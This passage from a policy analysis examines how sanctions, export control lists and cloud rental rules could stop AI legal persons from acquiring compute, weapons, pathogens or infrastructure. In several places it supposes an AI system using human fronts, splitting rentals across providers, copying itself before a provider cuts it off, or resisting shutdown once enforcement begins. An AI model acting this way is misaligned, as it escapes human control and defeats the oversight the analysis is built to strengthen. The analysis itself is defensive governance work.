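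Kerimov held his interest through a trust and a partnership in Guernsey. The 50 percent threshold applies to companies, but any interest a listed person has in a trust is enough to block the trust's assets, according to the compliance consultancy Comsure's *Guernsey-based Prosperity Investments, LP, linked to OFAC $216 million fine*. A compute ban could treat trusts the same way, since a trust can benefit an AI legal person that holds no shares.

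The case was unusually easy to prove because GVA's founders had met the real investor before his nephew took over. If an AI system used a human front from the start, investigators would have no such meeting to find. Liability without fault would still give fund managers a reason to ask whose money they were handling, but a manager who asks sensible questions can be deceived.

OFAC was also slow. It issued the notice that froze the Luminar shares in June 2022, more than four years after listing Kerimov, and fined GVA three years after that. The delay did limited harm because OFAC could still freeze the shares, but no later order could undo four years of AI training.

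### Why cautious firms refuse too much

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, but the salesman refused to sell to him because a warning on his TransUnion credit report said his name matched one on OFAC's list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. His wife bought the car instead. The case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), covered 8,185 people whose files carried such warnings.

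The dealer's caution made commercial sense. Suppose a seller of accelerators would earn $2,000 from an order and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that an AI legal person is behind it. If the fine for a mistake is $3 million, the expected fine is $3,000 and the seller is better off refusing, even though 999 of every 1,000 such customers are allowed to buy. Investigating would not help if it cost more than $2,000. A seller with a $2 million profit at stake would investigate, so small customers with foreign owners or complicated structures would suffer most.

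Banks might go further and refuse to serve AI legal persons at all. A bank that could be fined for processing a payment for accelerators would have to examine every payment an AI customer made, and closing the account would be cheaper. The AI legal person would keep its right to own property but have no practical way of paying for anything. A ban meant for one market would then apply in practice to all of them, although no legislator had voted for that.

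A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting liability without fault to large accelerator orders, where the profit would cover a proper investigation. It could also protect a bank or seller that had checked the register of AI legal persons and a verified statement of who owned the customer. The protection would have to end when the firm had reason to doubt what it had been told, or firms like GVA could escape liability by producing the paperwork.

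### Naming an AI system

OFAC could identify Tornado Cash by its blockchain addresses because the programs could not move. An AI system can open a new cryptocurrency address in seconds and work through a new company within days. Officials could try to list a digital fingerprint of its weights, but changing a single weight would change an ordinary fingerprint. Sanctions lists are therefore a poor way to keep AI systems in general away from compute. They would be more useful against the companies and people who repeatedly buy for these systems, whose names and bank accounts are harder to replace.

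A blocking order could also punish a registered AI legal person that broke the ban. It could shut the system down unless OFAC licensed it to pay for servers and electricity, as it can license a blocked human to pay for food and lawyers. The threat might deter a system that could still choose to comply. Once officials had begun the process, however, the system would have the same reason to resist as one that expects its owner to delete it. A safer first response would be to seize the hardware and close the accelerator market to everyone who helped.

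## Defining the barred assets with control lists

A ban on acquiring certain classes of assets has to define them, unlike sanctions, which can freeze everything a person owns. Sellers cannot refuse to supply "compute" or "critical infrastructure" without knowing what the terms cover. Export law has the most detailed definitions available, and a domestic ban could borrow its wording. Export law itself would not stop an AI legal person in Virginia from buying servers in Texas, because it applies to goods that leave the country or change hands abroad.

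### How a control list works

A control list describes goods precisely enough for a seller to check a product against it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries founded in 1996, agrees on one list of weapons and another of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member then writes the lists into its own law. In the United States, the State Department keeps the Munitions List, and the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. The Bureau follows Wassenaar's drafting closely. One of its corrections added quotation marks around defined terms to match Wassenaar's style (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020).

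The Commerce Control List covers AI chips in entry 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. The entry gives a technical description of the chips, the destinations for which exporters need a licence, and any exceptions. A compute ban could keep the technical description but apply to a class of buyers instead of a list of destinations.

No list can name every dangerous item, so export law adds catch-all clauses that require a licence for unlisted items intended for a forbidden end use. A seller who knows that an ordinary pump is going to a chemical weapons plant needs a licence for it. The Bureau can also impose a licence requirement by notifying one company. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence for any transfer to a foreign person of Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI developer Anthropic.

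A catch-all clause in a compute ban could forbid supplying any equipment that the supplier knows an AI legal person will use to train a model. This would cover products the drafters overlooked, but a seller who knew nothing about the buyer's plans would not break it, so the ban would still depend mainly on the list.

### Measuring a chip

Entry 3A090 measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines speed and precision. The basic operation is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

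TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Chip makers' data sheets usually count both operations already, so a seller can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Multiplying by bit length gives a chip the same score if it doubles its speed by halving its precision. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest score counts. The calculation ignores any advertised speed-up from skipping zeros.

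The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. It controls two groups of chips:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

An exemption covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres.

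Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Three other Nvidia chips show where the boundaries fall:

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bits | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 16 | 2,000 | 2.5 | outside the entry |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 2.9 | outside the entry |
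| RTX 4080 (gaming card) | 390 | 8 | 3,120 | 8.2 | exempt |
| H200 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 19.4 | controlled |

The H20 was 32 points below the performance threshold of 2,400, and its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres. If Nvidia had fitted the same performance into 740 square millimetres, the chip's performance density would have reached 3.2 and it would have needed a licence.

TPP also leaves out memory. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's TPP but more than 80 percent of its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, so an AI legal person could run many copies of itself effectively on H20s. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the listed thresholds. That summer the government agreed to grant licences.

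### Chips designed around the limits

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to stay below American export limits. The original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect that October. It controlled a chip only if it both met a processing threshold of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company responded with the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the chips inside the export versions as basically identical to the originals.

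A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange condition and introduced performance density. The Bureau wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI. Density makes it harder to avoid the rule by selling smaller chips. If a maker cut an H200 into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would still need a licence. If the maker cut it into ten, each part would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside the rule.

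The 2022 rule also covered unnamed products elsewhere on the Commerce list that met the same performance limits. Exporters complained that they might be unable to apply this clause, and the Bureau replaced it with named paragraphs in nine other entries. A domestic ban would need similar precision because it would cover sales by ordinary electronics shops, which have no export lawyers.

Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay under export limits because demand from Chinese customers justified the work. If AI legal persons became rich enough to be a significant market, chip makers would have the same reason to offer them a product just below the limit.

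### The rules at the end of 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing worldwide and added a control list entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy on chip exports to China. The Bureau had presumed it would refuse licences, but it now considers each application for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of the volume shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. JD Supra reports that the rule carried out President Trump's December announcement that he would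 allow such sales for a 25 percent fee.

AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800 by Introl's figures, about 1 percent below the new limit. The rule names it and the H200 as examples. The Bureau appears to have chosen a limit that fit products the government had already decided to allow.

A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-headquartered companies, and restricts large-scale remote use by Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination.

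Through these changes, the technical description of an advanced chip changed much less than the policy on who could have one, so a compute ban should refer to the description. If Congress barred AI legal persons from buying "any chip that needs a licence for China", a trade deal with China could change which chips they may buy in the United States.

### What a per-chip threshold misses

Seven H20s have a higher combined TPP than one H200. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the export controls depend on preventing buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no way to stop them. Combined chips lose some performance because chips that exchange data slowly spend more time waiting. The loss is smaller when running many separate copies of a model than when training one large model.

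Gaming cards are another gap. The RTX 4080's TPP is about a third higher than the H20's, and its density would put it in the stricter group if Nvidia sold it for data centres. The Bureau exempted such chips so that the entry would not cover more and more consumer products as they improved. That makes sense when a gamer in Shanghai wants one card, but it would be a weak reason to let an AI legal person buy 5,000.

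Older chips are cheap and scattered among thousands of owners. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulated the computing needs of several kinds of AI-powered attack and found that ten V100 chips provided more compute than the upper estimate for any of them. A buyer could get ten on eBay for a few thousand dollars. No one has yet proven that models small enough to run on them could carry out the attacks, but the computing needs are likely to fall as models become more efficient. No workable purchase ban could keep this much compute from an AI legal person, so a ban could realistically target only the much larger quantities needed to train a frontier model.

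Adding up the TPP of everything a buyer holds would cover weaker chips, gaming cards and old stock together. The November rule already does something similar by restricting remote use once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. That is about 758 H200s or 5,068 H20s. According to CustomsMobile, export licence applicants must also state the total TPP of each item they ship.

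A compute ban could cap an AI legal person's total holdings at, say, 100,000 TPP. It could then own six H200s, 42 H20s, 32 RTX 4080s or 50 V100s, which should be enough for bookkeeping. The cap would overstate how useful a large set of gaming cards is for training, but that error is on the safe side. Memory would need a separate limit. The main difficulty is that enforcing the cap requires knowing what the buyer already owns, whereas a per-chip threshold can be checked from the data sheet.

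### What smuggling shows about enforcement

On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. *5G CATS* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about the end user. The servers contained gaming cards as well as data-centre chips. Prosecutors had charged two other people in California in August 2025 over exports that allegedly began in October 2022, the month the controls started. In both cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

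Other reported sums are larger. About $1 billion of Nvidia chips reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025, and Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion of servers through intermediaries. These figures come from particular investigations and may overlap, so they can't be added together.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the paper had to extrapolate from reported cases and other partial evidence to undetected shipments. Even the low figure is a large amount of hardware, although it is a small fraction of the millions of such chips that Nvidia sells in a year. The controls seem to have made chips harder to get but not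 unobtainable.

An AI legal person would have an easier task than these smugglers. Chips bound for China have to cross borders, where customs officers can check them against the paperwork. A chip that a front company buys for an AI system might never leave a data centre in Virginia. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026 according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), would require advanced chips for export to have a way of verifying their location. That would help to find chips smuggled to China, but it would reveal little about who controls a chip in Virginia.

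### Weapons other than guns

The Munitions List has 21 categories, including missiles, warships and armed drones. The last category lets officials add any unlisted item that was designed or modified for military purposes and has substantial military use. A ban on AI legal persons acquiring anything on the list would be simple to write and would block little ordinary business.

Dual-use drones are harder to define with control lists. The Commerce list covers civilian drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, and some that can fly for half an hour in strong winds. An AI legal person that inspects pipelines might need a drone on the list. But soldiers in Ukraine have dropped grenades from small quadcopters that cost a few thousand dollars or less, and some of these fall below the list's limits. Endurance is a reasonable measure of a single drone's military value,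 but it works poorly for large fleets. A statute could bar armed drones and weapon-release equipment entirely, then limit the number of other drones an AI legal person may hold without a licence.

Wassenaar members agreed in 2013 to control the tools that create, deliver or direct intrusion software, which breaks into computers without detection. When the Bureau proposed its version in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licences to share the flaws they found and the software they used to test defences. Wassenaar added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks in 2017, and the Bureau adopted a narrower rule in 2021.

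A purchase ban would be less effective for intrusion software than for missiles, because a capable AI system may be able to write the software instead of buying it. The law would have to forbid making and using the software, as computer-crime statutes largely do already for humans.

### The pathogen law

Section 175b of title 18 of the U.S. Code already combines a list of barred persons with a list of barred assets. It forbids a "restricted person" to ship, possess or receive certain dangerous germs and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and ricin. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Restricted persons include most of the groups barred from having guns, along with members of terrorist organisations and most nationals of countries that the State Department designates as sponsors of terrorism. Congress could add AI legal persons to the list of restricted persons with a one-line amendment.

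The statute also covers anyone who "operates subject to the direction or control of" a terrorist organisation or a designated government. If similar wording applied to AI legal persons, a human laboratory manager who took orders from one would also become a restricted person. This is broader than the firearms rule on employees because it does not require employment. Drafters would again have to distinguish direction from advice, or every biologist who planned an experiment with an AI system might be committing a crime.

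Everyone else needs permission as well. A laboratory must register before it may hold a listed agent, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. An unregistered AI system would therefore be barred by default, as it would be under a purchase permit. Such a strict system is workable because only a few hundred American laboratories hold these agents, whereas millions of organisations buy computers.

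The list includes genetic material that can produce an infectious listed virus, so a buyer cannot avoid the list by ordering the virus's genome instead of the virus. It is less clear how the list would apply if a buyer ordered many short pieces of DNA, none dangerous alone, from several suppliers. Each supplier would need to know what the others had sold, as with split orders for chips.

### Critical infrastructure

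A 2001 statute, 42 U.S.C. § 5195c(e), defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. This broad definition is unlikely to go out of date, but a seller cannot use it to tell whether a particular warehouse or substation qualifies.

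Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, which are easier to identify but far too broad. The food and agriculture sector alone includes about 935,000 restaurants, and a ban that covered every business in the sixteen sectors would stop an AI legal person from buying any of them.

The CFIUS regulations, in part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, have an appendix that lists about forty kinds of infrastructure. It covers:

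- the generation and transmission facilities that make up the main electricity grid
- water systems that regularly serve at least 10,000 people
- oil refineries with a capacity of at least 300,000 barrels a day
- interstate gas pipelines at least 20 inches in diameter
- data centres located at the landing points of undersea cables

A buyer can check most of these facts before making an offer. The limits also go out of date slowly, since a town of 10,000 people needs water as much as it did twenty years ago. A second limit for refineries caps one owner's combined capacity at 500,000 barrels a day, which stops a buyer from collecting many medium-sized ones. For some systems, the appendix also covers companies that make or service the control equipment, although they own none of the infrastructure.

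The appendix has gaps because CFIUS needs it only for minority investments, not for takeovers. An AI legal person could buy the water system of a town of 9,000 people, or of fifty such towns, without acquiring anything on the list. The appendix also omits most ordinary data centres, so the compute part of the ban would have to cover them.

A statute could ban AI legal persons from acquiring the listed items and require a review when a smaller purchase fits the statute's broad definition. It could also count the total number of people that one owner supplies, so that small purchases across fifty towns are considered together. The outcome of a review would be uncertain, but only for buyers of assets close to the definition's boundary, not for buyers of ordinary businesses such as a sandwich shop.

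### Who should update the list

As computing technology improves, a narrow control list fails because people find substitutes for the listed items, and a broad one fails because it comes to cover ordinary products. In 1999 Apple's new desktop computer exceeded the American performance limit for exports to dozens of countries, and Apple advertised this by showing the computer surrounded by tanks. The government raised the limits, and after Wassenaar members agreed on a new performance measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the old measure with it.

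Congress is badly placed to keep technical details current. The pathogen statute used to refer to an appendix in the health regulations, but officials later replaced that appendix with a list elsewhere. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a ricin charge because the statute still referred to the old appendix. Congress did not correct the reference until 2019, years after the list had moved.

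An agency can act much faster, and it can consult people who understand the products. The Bureau worked with its technical advisory committees, which include industry members, to revise the chip thresholds in 2023. It sometimes acts before consulting the public because, it explained, a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. AI legal persons could do the same if they learned of a new limit in advance, and after *Ralls* the government could not easily confiscate what they had lawfully bought.

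Speed also makes the list easier to weaken. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a statement from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the November rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. White House priorities can therefore tighten or loosen a technical threshold.

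An international body would prevent AI legal persons from buying in the country with the shortest control list. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes one modelled on the Wassenaar Arrangement. It would set chip thresholds, classify buyers and update the list, while national agencies would issue the licences. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so one government can block a change that all the others want.

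For a national ban, Congress could write the formula and the purpose into the statute and let an agency set the limits. The agency could add products immediately, but could remove a product or raise a limit only after public notice and a vote in Congress. The health department already has to review the list of dangerous pathogens at least every two years. A chip list would need more frequent review, perhaps every six months. It would also need a rule about who may advise on it, because the companies that sell to AI legal persons understand the hardware best but would gain most from a higher limit.

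## Renting computing power instead of buying it

A control list names the chips an AI legal person may not buy, but cloud providers rent out the same chips by the hour. Firearms law and blocking sanctions both cover rentals. For years American export controls largely did not, so they show what can happen when a law governs the delivery of chips but not their remote use.

### What a cloud customer gets

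A customer opens an account with a name, an email address and a payment method, then chooses a type and number of machines. The provider starts them, often within minutes. The customer logs in over the internet, copies in its software and data, and pays for the time it uses. When the customer stops renting the machines, the provider clears them and rents them to someone else. The customer keeps the results, which can include the weights of a newly trained model.

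A customer that rents computing power never receives the chips, so it cannot sell or move them, and it loses access if it stops paying. Software can order and release machines through the provider's programming interface, so an AI system would not need a human to sign for a delivery or connect a cable. But customers that want thousands of accelerators usually negotiate a contract with the provider's sales staff to reserve them for months or years.

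### What $10 million rents or buys

Suppose an accelerator rents for $2.50 an hour and costs $50,000 to buy and install, including its share of the server and network. These are round figures, and real prices vary with the chip, the contract and the market.

A customer could rent 4 million accelerator-hours for $10 million. The same money would buy 200 accelerators, which would provide about 1.75 million hours in their first year if they were never idle. If running them cost nothing, the owner would need about two years and three months to reach 4 million hours.

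Running costs delay the break-even point. If power, cooling, repairs and staff come to $0.50 an hour for each accelerator, owning one saves $2 an hour compared with renting, so recovering the $50,000 takes 25,000 hours, or about two years and ten months. The table shows what $10 million provides if the owner sets part of it aside for running costs.

| Years of use | Accelerators bought | Accelerator-hours |
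|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 1.6 million |
| 2 | 170 | 3.0 million |
| 3 | 158 | 4.2 million |
| 5 | 139 | 6.1 million |

Buying chips becomes cheaper than renting them only if the owner keeps them busy. If they are in use 60 percent of the time and the running costs continue while they sit idle, the owner needs 5.7 years to break even, by which time newer chips may have made them poor value. The rental price matters as much. At $4 an hour, an owner who keeps the chips busy would break even in about twenty months, but at $1.50 it would take 5.7 years.

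A purchase ban's effect may depend more on when the compute is used than on its total cost. A renter could spend the $10 million in 30 days on about 5,600 accelerators, if a provider had that many free, while the owner of 200 can run only 200 at once. Such a ban would therefore do little to stop an AI legal person that wanted a large amount of compute for a month, but it would be a greater burden on one that wanted a steady supply for five years.

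### How Chinese companies rented what they could not buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover cloud computing, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's reasoning that a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

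In October 2023 the Bureau required licences for chips going to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not specify whether this included renting the chips' computing power to a Chinese company. Companies built data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to serve Chinese customers, and these countries became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

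INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The deal involved 32 racks of servers and was worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Such a renter gets almost everything a buyer would except legal ownership, because the operator would not have bought the hardware without the renter's order.

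Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their language models in rented Southeast Asian data centres too, and the American government has alleged that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used Nvidia chips abroad. The scale is uncertain. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 percent after the controls began, but a billing address does not show where the chips went or who used them.

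Rental can also make smuggling harder to notice. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). American officials suspect it of also diverting chips into China. A company with Chinese customers and a real data centre has a plausible reason to order thousands of accelerators, so the seller has little reason to suspect smuggling from the order alone.

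The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

### How the law caught up with rental

In its May 2025 guidance, the Bureau advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely, according to the National Law Review. The Bureau also warned that suppliers could need a licence if they knew that rented chips would be used to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial rental appeared to remain legal.

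The U.S. *Remote Access Security Act* would give the Bureau explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had still not passed it in mid-November, when the Bureau acted without it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that the supplier knows will give companies from China or other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. INF Tech's 32 racks would provide nearly seven times that amount. A data centre that already provides access above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future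 export restrictions.

The licence requirement still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre begins by serving Brazilian banks and later gives a Chinese developer access above the limit, the change of use requires a licence, even if the operator did not help import the hardware. Suppliers must tell their customers about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A compute ban could copy both provisions to stop a human-owned company from buying accelerators freely and then renting them all to an AI legal person.

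The Bureau also claims that some rentals were already illegal. It says the 2023 rule applied whenever a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its compute. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable. WilmerHale doubts that the Bureau has the authority for every part of the new rule, because the Bureau had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the assumption that it needed new powers. A legislature that wanted a compute ban to cover rental would avoid this dispute by saying so in the statute.

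Congress may soon settle the question for export controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the AI Overwatch Act, a separate bill on chip sales to China, now includes limits on remote access. On 3 December, according to the same report, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

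Like other export controls, the new rule covers only chips that leave the United States, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from an American data centre. A domestic ban on AI legal persons acquiring compute would need its own provisions on renting.

### Capping hours and operations

A provider can easily apply a cap on use because it already counts GPU-hours to prepare the bill. Choosing what to cap is harder. A yearly limit of 52,560 GPU-hours equals six H200s running all year, the most an AI legal person could own under a 100,000 TPP holding cap. But the renter could use all of those hours in a single day on 2,190 H200s.

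The November rule limits only how much compute a Chinese company can use at one time, so the company could run 757 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s, all year without triggering the requirement. That would give it 6.6 million chip-hours, more than the $10 million customer above would get. A ban would need to limit both the number of chips in use at once and the total chip-hours over a year.

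A cap on total operations would treat fast and slow chips more fairly than a cap on hours. Multiplying the chips' peak speed by the time rented gives the provider the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. The provider cannot know the actual number without monitoring the hardware more closely, but a cap can use the maximum.

A provider cannot see what a customer rents elsewhere. The November rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources and workloads as if they were one facility. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, 7,000 in total, would stay below the limit at every one. Splitting the work this way would mainly hinder training large models.

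A limit on renting computing power to AI legal persons should be an absolute amount, because a percentage limit would still let large providers rent them a great deal. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that Nvidia has said it will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their accelerators to Chinese companies. Under that rule, a provider with 100,000 accelerators could still rent 49,000 to Chinese companies.

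To stop customers from splitting their rentals among providers, each provider would have to report every customer's use to a central office that adds it up. That record would be sensitive, because a sudden increase in a company's computing can reveal that it is preparing a new product. A legislature might accept this for registered AI legal persons as a condition of their status. But a tally limited to them would miss a human who rents on an AI system's behalf. Extending it to every customer would let the government, and any hacker who broke in, track research across the whole industry.

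### Checking who the customer is

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and identified the account's beneficial owners. The proposal grew out of a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who rented American servers. It does not appear to have become a final rule.

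Under a rule like this, a provider could see who opened the account, who paid for it and where the logins came from, but not who was giving the account holder instructions. A human who opened an account for an AI system would have a genuine passport and bank card, so the check would find nothing wrong. The provider could ask customers to declare whom they are acting for, which would at least make a false answer punishable.

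When a reseller rents accelerators in bulk and rents them out again by the hour, the data centre knows only the reseller. The November rule covers access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chip suppliers must obtain information about the checks a foreign data centre makes on its own customers, and those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership. The rule also applies when the direct customer trains or provides models for a barred company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

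If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The Affiliates Rule had a similar default. The presumption suits large contracts better than small accounts, because a data centre can investigate the owners of a customer that wants 800 accelerators but not the owners of every customer that wants one for an afternoon.

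Identity checks also burden people the ban does not target. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have had to ask all customers where they were from to find the foreign ones. Under a compute ban, it would have to ask all customers to prove that they were human or represented a human-run company, and it would then hold copies of documents that could be stolen. Personhood credentials would reduce this risk, as would letting customers such as students rent fewer than, say, eight accelerators at once without showing identification.

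### Reporting large runs

The 2024 proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set an interim threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, above which developers had to report their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

That threshold would miss large rentals. If the $10 million customer rented H100s for 30 days, the chips could perform at most about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 16-bit precision, a seventh of the threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, a plausible rate for training, renting enough chips to reach the threshold would cost about $175 million. A reporting rule for AI legal persons would need a far lower threshold, and the provider would have to report before the run began.

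The provider can see that a customer has reserved thousands of chips together, and that the chips exchange large amounts of data and draw power steadily for weeks. This pattern suggests training, though a large scientific simulation may look similar. To be certain, the provider would have to inspect the customer's programs and data, which may include medical records or trade secrets. Some customers also use confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts the work so that even the provider cannot read it.

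The November rule's exemption based on use has the same problem. It allows unlimited rental for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The supplier does not run the data centre and would find it hard to tell whether chips that rank videos during the day train something else at night. A reporting rule based on the number of chips and the length of the booking would be cruder, but the provider could apply it without reading anyone's data.

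### Licensing long leases

Renting an accelerator for three years at $2.50 an hour costs $65,700, slightly more than the $63,140 it would cost to buy and run one for the same period. A customer that leases a whole building of accelerators this way has something close to ownership, especially if the provider may not end the contract early. A law could require AI legal persons to get a licence for leases like these and regulate short rentals only through the caps.

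The provider wrote the contract, so it knows how long the lease lasts, whether the customer has exclusive use and whether the customer may buy the equipment at the end. It can know all this without looking at the customer's data, which makes licensing the least intrusive of these measures. Officials could also examine long leases individually, because there would be far fewer of them than hourly rentals.

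A customer could avoid a 90-day limit by signing a series of 89-day contracts, or by having a different company sign each one. The law could count renewals as a single lease and add together the leases of related companies. It could also require a licence whenever a provider bought hardware to fill one customer's order, as INF Tech's provider did. But a provider that expected many AI customers could buy the hardware first and truthfully say it had no particular customer in mind.

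### The case for leaving rental open

Renting may be safer than buying because a human-owned provider can suspend an account or cut the power. Many cloud contracts already allow this when a customer breaks the rules. The government would not have to seize the machines, and it would not face a claim like the one Ralls made, since the provider already owns the hardware and could refund any unused payment.

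On this view, AI legal persons that were barred from buying compute could still rent it. They could use it to do useful work, while humans could keep the hardware and decline to renew the lease. This fits Salib and Goldstein's vaccine bargain.

The switch works only if the provider knows when to use it. An AI system that uses a human's account looks like any other customer. It may also copy itself elsewhere before anyone acts, since a one-terabyte model takes only about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A system that already had an account with another provider would lose little when the first cut it off. Providers would therefore need a way to warn one another immediately, and the right to refuse service based on a warning that might be wrong.

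A provider that earned a third of its revenue from one AI legal person could also hesitate to disconnect it over an ambiguous warning. The law could limit how much of a provider's capacity AI legal persons may rent in total and require contracts to allow immediate suspension when a regulator orders it. Regular tests would show whether the provider could carry out such an order without also disconnecting a hospital that used the same data center.

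The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. An AI system that rented servers to run itself and sold little would not be covered, and neither would its cloud provider.

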